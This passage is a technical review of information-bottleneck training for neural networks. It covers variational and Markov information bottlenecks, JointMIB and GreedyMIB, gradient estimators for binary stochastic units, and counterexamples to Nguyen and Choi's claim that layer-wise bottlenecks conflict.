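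Most of that advantage came at strong compression, where VIB collapsed. At $\beta = 0.005$ the difference was 1.6 points, and VIB had lower cross-entropy and better-calibrated probabilities. At equal measured information above about 3 nats, the end-to-end networks also had lower cross-entropy. The theoretical guarantee is too loose in practice to settle the matter. On one dataset, an estimated deficit of 0.025 nats allows a loss of up to 0.59.

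The study also contains a direct comparison with maximum likelihood, though Tavakoli and Bose do not present it as one. They report the test cross-entropy of the frozen network with its original output layer, which is simply a classifier trained by maximum likelihood:

| Dataset | Maximum likelihood (nats) | VIB, best of eight $\beta$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.116 | 0.137 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.917 | 0.970 |
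| CIFAR-10 | 1.189 | 1.222 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 1.223 | 1.269 |

VIB is worse on all four datasets, even with the best $\beta$ chosen in hindsight. Part of the difference comes from noise at test time, and the smallest $\beta$ tested was five times the value that worked best on MNIST in 2016. Still, given Tishby and Zaslavsky's argument about limited data, one would expect compression to help with only 5,000 training images per dataset.

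### A bottleneck on named concepts

Compression has a clearer purpose when a layer must do more than predict the label. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can read, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. With ordinary training, the concept values tend to also encode other details of the image that help predict the label, which makes them misleading as explanations. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on $I(X;C)$, the information that the concept layer $C$ holds about the input $X$. They tried a variational version and one that estimates the mutual information directly, and compared each with the same model trained without the penalty.

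| Dataset and model | No penalty | Variational | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds), soft joint model | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| CUB, autoregressive model | 76.1% | 77.7% | 77.4% |
| AwA2 (animals), soft joint model | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| AwA2, autoregressive model | 88.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| aPY (objects), soft joint model | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

On CUB, the penalty raised class accuracy for every model Galliamov and colleagues tried, and on aPY it added more than five points to the soft joint model. On AwA2 it raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. An unrestricted network that predicts only the label scored 91.9% on CUB, 89.3% on AwA2 and 86.6% on aPY, above every concept model in the table. The penalty recovers part of the accuracy lost by forcing predictions through named concepts, and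 they also report that it reduces leakage of other image details into the concepts.

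## Every layer a bottleneck: the Markov objective and its relation to maximum likelihood

VIB treats one layer as a bottleneck and leaves the others to the cross-entropy. Nguyen and Choi (2017), in *Layer-wise Learning of Stochastic Neural Networks with Information Bottleneck*, gave every hidden layer its own information-bottleneck problem, and their 2019 paper developed the scheme under the name Markov information bottleneck. For a network with hidden layers $Z_1,\dots,Z_L$ there are $L$ problems:

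$$\min_{p(z_l \mid x)} \; -I(Z_l;Y) + \beta_l\, I(Z_l;X), \qquad l = 1,\dots,L$$

Nguyen and Choi reject posing a single problem for all the hidden layers together, $Z = (Z_1,\dots,Z_L)$, because it ignores the chain structure. A short calculation supports them. Each later layer depends on $X$ and $Y$ only through $Z_1$, so the later layers add no information about either beyond what $Z_1$ holds. Hence $I(Z;X) = I(Z_1;X)$ and $I(Z;Y) = I(Z_1;Y)$, and the single problem would constrain only the first layer.

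However, the $L$ problems share variables. The encoder of the second layer contains the encoder of the first, so a change that helps one layer can hurt the next. Nguyen and Choi argue that the layers' optima usually conflict, and their two training schemes, JointMIB and GreedyMIB, are compromises between these optima.

### Two distributions that nobody can compute

Their binary stochastic units output 1 with probability $\sigma(a)$, the sigmoid of the weighted input $a$. Given $z_{l-1}$, the units of layer $l$ are independent, so $p(z_l \mid z_{l-1})$ is a simple product. The encoder from the input to a deep layer has to average over every state of the layers in between:

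$$p(z_l \mid x) = \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_{l-1}} \prod_{i=1}^{l} p(z_i \mid z_{i-1}), \qquad z_0 = x$$

For the second layer of a network with 512 units per layer, this is a sum of $2^{512}$ terms, or about $10^{154}$. The relevance decoder $p(y \mid z_l)$ depends on this encoder and, as in VIB, on the unknown data distribution.

Exact values can be computed only for tiny networks, such as the one Nguyen and Choi use to plot the information plane, which has 4,096 possible inputs and at most ten units in each hidden layer. Sampling $z_l$ takes just one pass through a network of any size, so the bounds use only samples and the layer-to-layer distributions.

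### Relevance: the rest of the network as decoder

In VIB, the layers after the bottleneck stand in for the relevance decoder. Nguyen and Choi apply the same idea at every depth. The decoder for $Z_l$ is whatever lies between $Z_l$ and the output:

$$p(\hat y \mid z_l) = \mathbb{E}_{z_L \sim p(z_L \mid z_l)}\big[\,p(\hat y \mid z_L)\,\big]$$

No hidden layer needs a classifier of its own. The weights of a middle layer help to encode the layers after it and to decode the layers before it. Substituting this decoder gives each layer a loss,

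$$\tilde H(Y \mid Z_l) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z_l \sim p(z_l \mid x)} \log p(\hat Y = y \mid z_l)$$

and the variational relevance is $\tilde I(Z_l;Y) = H(Y) - \tilde H(Y \mid Z_l)$. As in VIB, it is a lower bound on the true relevance, and a better decoder narrows the gap.

Now let $l = 0$, with $Z_0 = X$. The inner average disappears and the loss becomes $-\mathbb{E}\log p(\hat Y = y \mid x)$, which is the maximum-likelihood loss. To compare it with the losses of deeper layers, move one layer down the chain:

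$$\log p(\hat y \mid z_l) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z_{l+1} \mid z_l}\big[p(\hat y \mid z_{l+1})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z_{l+1} \mid z_l}\big[\log p(\hat y \mid z_{l+1})\big]$$

The equality holds because the output depends on $z_l$ only through $z_{l+1}$, and the inequality is Jensen's. Averaging both sides over the data and over samples of $z_l$, and repeating for each layer, gives

$$H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\log p(\hat Y = Y \mid X) = \tilde I(Z_0;Y) \ge \tilde I(Z_1;Y) \ge \dots \ge \tilde I(Z_L;Y)$$

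So the log-likelihood, apart from the constant $H(Y)$, is the variational relevance of the input layer, and no deeper layer has a larger one.

A network with a single hidden binary unit shows the size of the effect. Suppose the unit is on half the time for some input, and the output gives the correct label probability 0.9 when the unit is on and 0.5 when it is off. Maximum likelihood averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so the loss is $-\log_2 0.7 = 0.515$ bits. The layer loss averages the logarithms, which gives $\tfrac12(0.152 + 1) = 0.576$ bits.

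In *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025) train binary units on the same kind of bound and give the gap exactly. It is $D_{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x,y)\big)$, the divergence between the hidden unit's distribution given only the input and its distribution given both the input and the label. In the example, the correct label raises the probability that the unit was on from 0.5 to $0.45/0.70 = 0.643$. The divergence of $(0.5, 0.5)$ from $(0.643, 0.357)$ is 0.061 bits, which accounts for the gap.

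They expect the gap to be small because a label with $K$ classes can provide at most $\log K$ of information about the hidden units. But that bound applies to mutual information, and the divergence here runs in the opposite direction and is unbounded. Their own networks are fairly safe from a large gap because fixed output weights average over many units, which rules out the extreme predictions that an ordinary output layer can make.

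### How maximum likelihood and a layer's loss can diverge

Return to the toy problem, in which the bit $A$ agrees with the label 90% of the time. Let $Z_1$ copy $A$ exactly, let $Z_2$ copy $Z_1$ but flip 10% of the time, and let the output agree with $Z_2$ with probability $c$. Only $c$ varies:

| $c$ | Maximum-likelihood loss (bits) | Loss of layer $Z_2$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.567 | 0.680 |
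| 0.90 | 0.505 | 0.723 |
| 0.99 | 0.469 | 1.208 |
| 1 | 0.469 | infinite |

The likelihood is highest at $c = 1$, where the output repeats $Z_2$. The flips in $Z_2$ then make the output disagree with $A$ 10% of the time, as often as the label does, so the network's predicted probabilities are exactly right. But $Z_2$ differs from the label in 18% of cases, where the last step gives the label zero probability, so the layer's loss is infinite.

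Nguyen and Choi's case against maximum likelihood rests on the possibility of raising the log-likelihood without raising the variational relevance of the hidden layers. The table confirms that this can happen, but also limits what we can conclude from it. $Z_2$ is the same in every row, with a true relevance of 0.320 bits, and only the decoder changes. A fall in variational relevance can mean either that the layer has lost information or that the rest of the network decodes it differently, and the inequalities do not distinguish the two cases.

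The deepest layer's loss is an upper bound on the maximum-likelihood loss, so if training lowers it to 0.680 bits, the maximum-likelihood loss is at most 0.680 bits. Raising the deepest layer's variational relevance thus raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The likelihood itself can still fall while the layer's loss improves, as happens when $c$ goes from $0.90$ to $0.82$.

The layer losses also change how much noise is optimal. Raiko, Berglund and colleagues (2014), in *Techniques for Learning Binary Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that making a hidden unit random never improves the deepest layer's loss. That loss is an average over the unit's two values, so always choosing the better value is at least as good as mixing them. Randomness can improve the true likelihood, however. In their example, the label is a fair coin flip whatever the input, and the output gives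 90% probability to the label that matches a hidden bit. If the hidden bit is random, the network predicts 50–50 and its maximum-likelihood loss is 1 bit, the minimum. If the hidden bit is fixed, the loss is 1.74 bits. The deepest layer's loss is 1.74 bits in both cases, even though the random bit gives better predictions.

This matches what Alemi and colleagues saw in VIB at $\beta = 0$, where the noise shrank towards zero. In a network with bottlenecks at every layer, the relevance terms of the deeper layers tend to reduce the noise, and the compression terms counteract this.

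If the noise vanishes and every layer becomes deterministic, each average over $z_{l+1}$ has a single term, Jensen's inequality becomes an equality, and every layer has the same loss, the ordinary cross-entropy. Adding up the relevance terms of all layers then only multiplies the cross-entropy by a constant, so only the compression terms distinguish the objective from maximum likelihood. When the network is nearly deterministic, the relevance terms differ very little.

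In the preprint, Nguyen and Choi make a small error about labels with several parts, such as the pixels of a missing half of an image. They state that a layer's loss is the sum of separate losses for the parts. This holds only for the last hidden layer, since the outputs are independent given $z_L$. Given an earlier layer, outputs that depend on the same later units are correlated. For example, if two outputs both copy one random hidden bit, (1, 1) has probability 0.5, so the loss is 1 bit. Separate losses add up to 2 bits because they ignore the correlation. Capturing such correlations is one of the main reasons to use a stochastic network for these labels.

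### Compression: two bounds in sequence

The compression term contains $p(z_l \mid x)$ and $p(z_l)$, and neither is computable. Nguyen and Choi replace them in two steps. They begin with the data-processing inequality:

$$I(Z_l;X) \le I(Z_l;Z_{l-1})$$

The right-hand side is Tishby and Zaslavsky's compression term. It involves only the known layer-to-layer distribution and the marginal $p(z_l)$. Expanding $I(Z_l;Z_{l-1},X)$ in two ways shows that the bound exceeds the original by $I(Z_l;Z_{l-1} \mid X)$, which measures the noise from earlier layers that layer $l$ carries forward. The excess is zero for the first hidden layer because the layer before it is the input.

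The marginal $p(z_l)$ is still intractable, so Nguyen and Choi substitute a distribution $q(z_l) = \prod_i q(z_{l,i})$ that treats the units as independent. This gives

$$\tilde I(Z_l;Z_{l-1}) := \sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \mathbb{E}_{z_{l-1}}\, D_{KL}\big(p(z_{l,i} \mid z_{l-1})\,\|\,q(z_{l,i})\big) \;\ge\; I(Z_l;Z_{l-1})$$

where $n_l$ is the number of units in the layer. Each $q(z_{l,i})$ is a coin with a learned bias. If a unit fires with probability $p$ on a given pass and its coin has bias $q$, its contribution is $p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, so the whole sum takes no more effort than evaluating the layer.

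The excess of this second bound is $D_{KL}(p(z_l)\,\|\,q(z_l))$, which splits into two parts. One comes from coins whose biases differ from the units' average firing rates, and training can remove it. The other is the total correlation, $\sum_i H(Z_{l,i}) - H(Z_l)$, which is zero only when the units are independent. It doesn't depend on $q$, so only the encoder can reduce it, by making the units less correlated. *Information Dropout* (2016) proves that, for a single noisy layer, training with a factorised marginal is equivalent to adding the total correlation to the loss with the same weight $\beta$.

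For example, suppose the previous layer holds one fair bit, and two units each copy it independently with a 10% chance of error. Each unit carries 0.531 bits of information about the previous layer, so the bound for the pair is 1.062 bits, which is more than the previous layer contains. The pair carries only 0.742 bits, and the difference of 0.320 bits is the total correlation between the two units.

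Nguyen and Choi consider the factorised marginal an advantage because it pushes units to represent independent features. But duplicate units can be useful in a noisy network. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that two random binary neurons reporting the same feature give more information together than their deterministic counterparts do. Here, the second copy adds 0.211 bits of information but incurs a penalty of 0.531 bits.

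The penalty for binary units is also bounded. Once each $q(z_{l,i})$ matches the unit's average firing rate, each unit contributes at most 1 bit, so a layer of 512 units contributes at most 512 bits. At $\beta = 10^{-4}$, the weight that Nguyen and Choi chose for MNIST, this adds at most 0.051 bits per layer to the loss. That is small compared with the 3.3-bit cross-entropy of an untrained ten-class network, but it can matter once the cross-entropy falls to a few hundredths of a bit.

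The first author's master's thesis, *Parametric Information Bottleneck to Optimize Stochastic Neural Networks* (Nguyen Tang, 2018), presents an earlier version of the method. It writes the compression term as $H(Z_l) - H(Z_l \mid Z_{l-1})$ and considers estimating $H(Z_l)$ directly from $M$ samples. The known bound on the bias of such an estimate is $\log(1 + (2^{n_l}-1)/M)$. For 512 units and 16 samples, this bound is 508 bits, which is too loose to guarantee a useful estimate.

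The direct estimate can also be numerically unstable, because any single state of a large layer has a tiny probability. The thesis avoided this by bounding the entropy with Jensen's inequality. The resulting penalty equals the average divergence between the layer's distributions for two randomly chosen states of the previous layer. For a unit that fires 90% of the time for half of those states and 10% of the time for the rest, the penalty is 1.27 bits, although the unit carries only 0.53 bits about the previous layer. The penalty grows without limit as the unit becomes deterministic. The learned coins in the later version give exactly 0.53 bits for this unit, which is a clear improvement.

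### JointMIB

JointMIB adds up the layers' objectives and trains all the weights together:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{joint} = \sum_{l=0}^{L} \gamma_l \Big[\tilde H(Y \mid Z_l) + \beta_l\, \tilde I(Z_l;Z_{l-1})\Big], \qquad \gamma_l \ge 0$$

The weight $\gamma_l$ sets how much layer $l$ counts, and $\beta_l$ sets how strongly it compresses. The sum starts at the input, $l = 0$, where the compression term is a constant, which Nguyen Tang sets to $H(X)$, so the $l = 0$ term contributes only the maximum-likelihood loss. In their experiments, Nguyen and Choi set every $\gamma_l$ to 1 and used a single $\beta$ for all hidden layers.

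One training step, in the form the thesis gives, runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of labelled examples.
2. For each input, draw $M$ samples of $z_1$. For each of those, draw $M$ samples of $z_2$, and continue to the last hidden layer.
3. Estimate every layer's relevance term from these samples. A sample of $z_l$ has a tree of later samples growing from it, and the average of $p(\hat y \mid z_L)$ over the tree's end points estimates $p(\hat y \mid z_l)$.
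4. Estimate every layer's compression term from the same samples.
5. Compute the gradient of the weighted sum and update the weights.

Step 5 runs into a difficulty that VIB avoids. A Gaussian code moves smoothly with its mean and standard deviation, but a binary sample stays the same under most small changes of the weights and then jumps. Nguyen and Choi tried several approximate gradients and found that one by Raiko and colleagues worked best. It writes the sample as its average plus noise:

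$$z = \sigma(a) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma(a) & \text{with probability } \sigma(a) \\ -\sigma(a) & \text{with probability } 1 - \sigma(a) \end{cases}$$

With a weighted input of 2.2, the average is 0.90. The sample is $0.90 + 0.10 = 1$ on 90% of passes and $0.90 - 0.90 = 0$ on the rest. The backward pass treats $\epsilon$ as a constant and differentiates only $\sigma(a)$, so it uses the slope $0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.09$ whether the sample is 1 or 0.

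The result is biased because the distribution of $\epsilon$ in fact depends on $a$. Raiko and colleagues expect the bias to be small because the noise averages zero for every $a$. Its size depends on the curvature of the loss between 0 and 1. In the one-unit example, with a logistic output of 0.9 when the unit is on and 0.5 when it is off, the estimated gradient of the layer loss is on average about 12% larger than the true gradient.

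A modest bias seems worth accepting. Raiko and colleagues compared five estimators on MNIST digits, using two hidden layers of 200 units. With 20 samples per input, their modestly biased estimator reached a test error of 1.63%, against 2.72% for the best unbiased estimator and 7.86% for a cruder biased one that sets the slope to 1. The corresponding deterministic network had an error of 1.51%, so the randomness did not improve accuracy here.

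JointMIB does not require binary units. In *Cell Variational Information Bottleneck Network*, Zhai, Ju and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of per-layer objective with Gaussian layers and a fixed standard normal marginal, so they can compute the gradient with the reparameterisation trick. They found that the noise in every layer shrinks towards zero as all the $\beta_l$ approach zero, and that setting $\beta_l$ near zero only in the earlier layers recovers ordinary VIB.

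Zhai and colleagues' extension to residual networks weakens the compression term. Each block in a residual network adds its result to an unaltered copy of its input, and the extension applies the noise and the penalty to the result before this addition. A block could output pure noise with no penalty, and the next block would still receive the copy. The penalty therefore no longer bounds the information that passes from block to block.

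### The number of samples

In practice, how much the layers' relevance terms differ depends on $M$. If each sample of $z_l$ has only one continuation to the output, the average inside the logarithm is a single probability, so the expected value of every layer's estimated loss is the loss of the deepest layer. In the one-unit example, the estimate of the maximum-likelihood loss averages 0.576 bits with one sample and 0.545 with two, and it approaches 0.515 as the number of samples grows.

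This difference affected results when Raiko and colleagues trained networks to fill in the lower half of a digit from the upper half, a task where several completions may be plausible. Increasing the number of samples used in training from one to 20 cut the negative log-likelihood on test images from 59.8 to 53.8.

Using more samples takes much more computation in a deep network, because the tree in step 2 has $M^L$ end points for each input. With the 16 samples that Nguyen Tang used in training, there are 256 end points for two hidden layers, about 65,000 for four and more than a million for five. The thesis describes this exponential growth as a limitation and suggests, but does not develop, a scheme with a fixed number of samples per layer.

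Each loss contains only two nested averages, one over $z_l$ and one over the ways to continue from it, so one could draw $M$ samples at each hidden layer before the last and run $M$ passes from each. With five hidden layers and $M = 16$, this takes roughly a thousand passes per input instead of a million. The exponential growth in computation therefore comes from the sampling tree and is not required by the objective. Running just $M$ separate passes from input to output would take even less computation, but it would leave each hidden sample with one continuation, so the hidden layers' relevance terms would all equal the deepest layer's.

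### The weights that give maximum likelihood

With the weights written out, the relation to maximum likelihood and VIB is a matter of which terms remain:

| Weights | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| $\gamma_0 = 1$, all others 0 | The maximum-likelihood loss |
| $\gamma_L = 1$, all others 0, $\beta_L = 0$ | The deepest layer's loss, an upper bound on the maximum-likelihood loss |
| $\gamma_L = 1$, all others 0, $\beta_L > 0$, earlier layers deterministic | VIB with a factorised marginal |
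| All $\gamma_l = 1$, all $\beta_l = 0$ | The sum of $L+1$ losses, one for each starting layer |
| All $\gamma_l = 1$, $\beta_l = \beta > 0$ for hidden layers | JointMIB as Nguyen and Choi train it |

The fourth row corresponds to Nguyen Tang's interpretation, in which each $\tilde H(Y \mid Z_l)$ is the maximum-likelihood loss of a shorter network that takes $Z_l$ as its input. Without compression, JointMIB trains the full network and all its shortened versions at once by maximum likelihood, with shared weights.

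Nguyen and Choi describe maximum likelihood as a special case of their method. This is true of the variational objective, but not of the information-bottleneck problems it approximates. At the input layer ($l = 0$), the exact relevance is $I(X;Y)$, which depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. Training can change the variational relevance only because the network's predictions are imperfect, so maximum likelihood at this layer only closes the decoder's gap. At a hidden layer, training can also lower the loss by putting more information about the label into the layer.

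The sum also changes the effective values of $\beta$ and the learning rate. In a nearly deterministic network with $L$ hidden layers, the JointMIB loss contains $L+1$ nearly identical cross-entropy terms. With two hidden layers, $\beta = 10^{-4}$ therefore acts like a weight of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ in a loss with one cross-entropy term. Under plain gradient descent, the repeated terms also act like a learning rate $L+1$ times as large. Comparing training speed at the same nominal learning rate therefore somewhat favours JointMIB, whatever its effect on the layers.

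### GreedyMIB

GreedyMIB uses the same bounds but trains the layers in order. It first minimises $\tilde H(Y \mid Z_1) + \beta_1 \tilde I(Z_1;X)$, then fixes the encoder of $Z_1$ and minimises the objective of $Z_2$, and so on up the network. Each layer gets the best trade-off possible given the layers already fixed. The weights $\gamma_l$ are no longer needed because the objectives are minimised separately.

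The stages overlap because the loss of $Z_1$ depends on all the layers after it. Those layers serve as its decoder, so the first stage trains them too. In the next stage, the weights between $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ become an encoder with their own compression penalty. Gradients still have to travel back from the output to the layer being trained. The forward-forward method that Jaiswal and colleagues adapt separates the layers more fully, since each layer has its own fixed output weights and no gradient passes between layers.

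Nguyen and Choi report that GreedyMIB takes a lot of computation and that it is hard to tell when a layer has trained long enough to move on. Later layers also cannot recover information that the fixed early layers have discarded. In the toy problem, an exact bottleneck with $\beta_1 = 0.55$ makes $Z_1$ a copy of $A$ with 10% noise, which holds 0.320 bits about the label. If the second layer has $\beta_2 = 0.37$, its own optimum would be a copy with 1% noise and 0.506 bits, but it cannot reach that from $Z_1$.

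## Whether all layers can be optimal at the same time

In that example the first layer had the heavier compression penalty, so it discarded information that the second layer's optimum contains. Nguyen and Choi claim much more generally that two chained bottlenecks conflict at almost any weights, and they use this to justify a compromise such as JointMIB's weighted sum. The claim is false. Both layers can reach their optimum in cases where the theorem rules this out, and they can also conflict in cases where the theorem allows both to be optimal.

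### The theorem and its proof

We assume the chain $Y \to X \to Z_1 \to Z_2$ and $H(Y \mid X) > 0$, so the input does not fully determine the label. As before, each layer has its own objective, $\mathcal{L}_l = -I(Z_l;Y) + \beta_l\, I(Z_l;X)$, with a finite weight $\beta_l > 0$.

According to the theorem, no choice of $p(z_1 \mid x)$ and $p(z_2 \mid z_1)$ minimises both objectives, except in what Nguyen and Choi call the collapse mode. This covers two situations:

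- Sufficiency: $Z_2$ is a sufficient statistic of $Z_1$ for $X$ and $Y$, so it keeps everything that $Z_1$ holds about the input.
- Independence: $Z_2$ is independent of $Z_1$, so it is pure noise.

They state that the layers conflict if and only if they are outside the collapse mode. The proof that layers outside this mode conflict is by contradiction. It has four steps once $\beta$ is moved to the compression term.

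1. Because $Z_2$ depends on the input only through $Z_1$, $I(Z_2;X) = I(Z_1;X) - I(Z_1;X \mid Z_2)$, and the same holds with $Y$ in place of $X$.
2. Substituting these into the second objective and subtracting the first gives

$$\mathcal{L}_2 - \mathcal{L}_1 = (\beta_2 - \beta_1)\, I(Z_1;X) - \mathcal{L}_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = \beta_2\, I(Z_1;X \mid Z_2) - I(Z_1;Y \mid Z_2)$$

3. Suppose that one pair of mappings minimises both objectives. Then both have zero slope with respect to $p(z_1 \mid x)$, once multipliers $\lambda_1(x)$ and $\lambda_2(x)$ account for the rule that probabilities sum to one. Therefore

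$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_c}{\partial p(z_1 \mid x)} = (\beta_2 - \beta_1)\frac{\partial I(Z_1;X)}{\partial p(z_1 \mid x)} + \lambda_1(x) - \lambda_2(x)$$

4. Outside the collapse mode, the left side depends on $p(z_2 \mid z_1)$. The right side does not. Nguyen and Choi conclude that the two sides cannot be equal.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth does not follow. An equation can have solutions even when only one side depends on the variable, as $x^2 = 4$ does. The assumption in step 3 supplies one particular $p(z_2 \mid z_1)$, and the equation has to hold only for that one. A valid proof would have to show that no $p(z_2 \mid z_1)$ satisfies the equation, which is impossible because some do.

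### Two noisy bits that are both optimal

Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz (2017), in *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem*, studied the same kind of chain as a problem in data compression. They looked for successive refinability, a property older than the information bottleneck. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) traces it to Equitz and Cover, who asked in 1991 whether one can encode a signal in stages so that every prefix of the code is as good as a code designed for that length. A network goes in the opposite order, from the finest description to the coarsest, but the condition is the same.

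Let $R(\mu)$ be the smallest $I(Z;X)$ that allows a relevance of $\mu$. Yang and colleagues show that a source is successively refinable at relevance levels $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_L$ exactly when there is a chain $Y \to X \to Z_1 \to \dots \to Z_L$ in which every layer satisfies

$$I(Z_l;X) = R(\mu_l) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Z_l;Y) \ge \mu_l$$

The condition is that every layer lies on the information curve. The encoders process long blocks of inputs together, but the condition involves only one input at a time, so it applies directly to a chain of stochastic layers.

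When $X$ is a fair bit and the label is a copy of $X$ with random flips, they derive the same closed form as for the correlated coins earlier, and the optimal layer is also a copy of $X$ with random flips. They use Mrs. Gerber's lemma, a standard lower bound on the entropy of a bit after it passes through a noisy channel, to prove that no layer does better. Two rounds of random flips are equivalent to one round with a higher flip probability, so every layer can add flips to the layer before it and stay on the curve.

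Consider the toy problem without the irrelevant bit $B$, so that $X$ is a fair bit and $Y$ is $X$ flipped with probability 0.1. Let $Z_1$ be $X$ flipped with probability 0.05, and let $Z_2$ be $Z_1$ flipped with probability 1/6. Then $Z_2$ differs from $X$ with probability $0.05 \times \tfrac56 + 0.95 \times \tfrac16 = 0.2$. This example is not in Yang et al. or in Nguyen and Choi, but its numbers follow from the closed form.

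| | $Z_1$ | $Z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of differing from $X$ | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Probability of differing from $Y$ | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| $I(Z;X)$, bits | 0.714 | 0.278 |
| $I(Z;Y)$, bits | 0.416 | 0.173 |
| $\beta$ at which the layer is optimal | 0.493 | 0.604 |
| Objective at that $\beta$ | −0.064 | −0.005 |

The $\beta$ values are the slopes of the information curve at the two points. Since the curve is concave, each layer is the global optimum at its own $\beta$. *On the Relevance-Complexity Region of Scalable Information Bottleneck* (Mahvari, Kobayashi and Zaidi, 2020) has a closed form that gives the same limits. A layer with 0.714 bits about the input can have at most 0.416 bits of relevance, and a layer with 0.278 bits can have at most 0.173.

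So both layers are optimal, and the pair is outside the collapse mode. $Z_2$ is not independent of $Z_1$, since the two agree five times out of six. It is also not sufficient, since it has lost 0.436 of the 0.714 bits about the input. The theorem's other condition also holds, with $H(Y \mid X) = 0.469$ bits.

The example can also be put into the equation of step 3. Keep $\beta_1 = 0.493$ and $\beta_2 = 0.604$, and differentiate with respect to the flip probability of $Z_1$ at 0.05. The multipliers drop out, because changing a flip probability leaves the total probability at one. The right side is −0.469 whatever $Z_2$ does. The left side varies with the probability that $Z_2$ flips $Z_1$:

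| Probability that $Z_2$ flips $Z_1$ | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copy) | 0 | −0.469 |
| 0.10 | −0.417 | −0.469 |
| 1/6 | −0.469 | −0.469 |
| 0.25 | −0.482 | −0.469 |
| 0.50 (independent) | −0.469 | −0.469 |

The left side depends on $p(z_2 \mid z_1)$, as Nguyen and Choi say, but it still equals the right side at the optimum.

The top row shows an error in the other half of the equivalence. If the two weights are equal, Nguyen and Choi are right that there is no conflict when $Z_2$ keeps everything in $Z_1$, because there is effectively only one problem to solve. With weights of 0.493 and 0.604, however, $Z_1$ needs 5% noise and $Z_2$ needs 20%, so the two layers cannot both be optimal if $Z_2$ is an exact copy of $Z_1$. Independence does not guarantee agreement either, because a layer of pure noise is optimal only for $\beta_2 \ge 0.64$.

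For these bits, whether both layers can be optimal at once depends on the relative size of the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. If $\beta_2 \ge \beta_1$, the second layer's optimum is at least as noisy as the first's, so the second layer can reach it by adding flips. If $\beta_2 < \beta_1$ and $\beta_2 < 0.64$, the second layer's optimum holds more information about the input than the first's, so by the data-processing inequality the two layers can't both be optimal. Nguyen and Choi give an extreme case in which the first layer discards all information about the input but the second layer's optimum is informative.

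### Why Gaussian variables are not an exception

Nguyen and Choi accept that their theorem allows optimal layers when $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian. They explain that the optimal layers are then linear transforms of $X$, which makes $Z_2$ a sufficient statistic of $Z_1$. This explanation omits the noise in the known solution, which Kline and Palmer (2021) restate in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* as a linear map plus independent Gaussian noise, $Z = AX + \xi$. Without the noise, $I(Z;X)$ would be infinite.

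For a single Gaussian input with variance 1 and noise of variance 1, the best coefficient is

$$A^2 = \frac{(1-\lambda)/\beta - 1}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X \mid Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

as long as $\beta < 1 - \lambda$. Suppose $\lambda = \tfrac14$, so that the input holds exactly 1 bit about the label. At $\beta_1 = 0.5$ the optimal first layer is $Z_1 = \sqrt2\,X + \xi_1$, with 0.792 bits about the input and 0.5 about the label. At $\beta_2 = 0.625$ the optimum has 0.424 and 0.292 bits, and $Z_2 = \sqrt{2/3}\,Z_1 + \xi_2$ attains it. The fresh noise has removed 0.368 bits about the input, so $Z_2$ is not sufficient. The Gaussian case is therefore a second counterexample to the theorem. Yang and colleagues had already proved refinability for a single Gaussian input.

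The paper's other example of harmony has a similar flaw. In it, $Z_2$ is the mean of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution centred on $Z_1$, and Nguyen and Choi call $Z_2$ a sufficient statistic of $Z_1$ for $X$. The mean is sufficient only in the sense that it keeps all the information the draws contain about $Z_1$, and the draws contain less information than the exact value of $Z_1$. If the distribution has covariance $\Sigma$, the mean is $Z_1$ plus noise of covariance $\Sigma/n$, which generally loses information about the input for any finite $n$.

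### Which distributions allow it

Fair bits and single Gaussians are very special, and real data are neither. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, looked for a general test. Every value $z$ of a layer corresponds to a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ over the inputs that could have produced it. In a chain, the second layer's distributions are averages of the first layer's:

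$$p(x \mid z_2) = \sum_{z_1} p(z_1 \mid z_2)\, p(x \mid z_1)$$

Two optimal layers can form a chain only if each $p(x \mid z_2)$ is a weighted average of the distributions $p(x \mid z_1)$, meaning that it lies in their convex hull. Charvin and colleagues prove that for finitely many inputs this condition is also sufficient, if no two different mixtures of $Z_1$'s values give the same distribution over inputs. A linear program can check this condition. In the example with two noisy bits, the probability that $X = 1$ is 0.05 or 0.95 given $Z_1$ and 0.2 or 0.8 given $Z_2$. Both 0.2 and 0.8 lie between 0.05 and 0.95, so the condition holds.

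They establish successive refinability in three cases:

- $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian, with any number of dimensions. This follows from Kline and Palmer's analysis.
- The input fully determines the label.
- $X$ and $Y$ are both binary, with any joint distribution. The proof covers two layers.

With a binary input, the convex hull is an interval that shrinks steadily as $\beta$ rises. With three possible inputs, the distributions are points in a triangle. If both layers effectively take two values, each layer gives a line segment through the point $p(x)$, because averaging over a layer's values must recover the overall input distribution. One segment can contain the other only if they lie on the same line. In most of the randomly drawn problems with three inputs and three labels, the line turned as $\beta$ changed, so the two optimal layers did not form a chain. The condition held more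 often when the finer layer took three values and its segment became a triangle.

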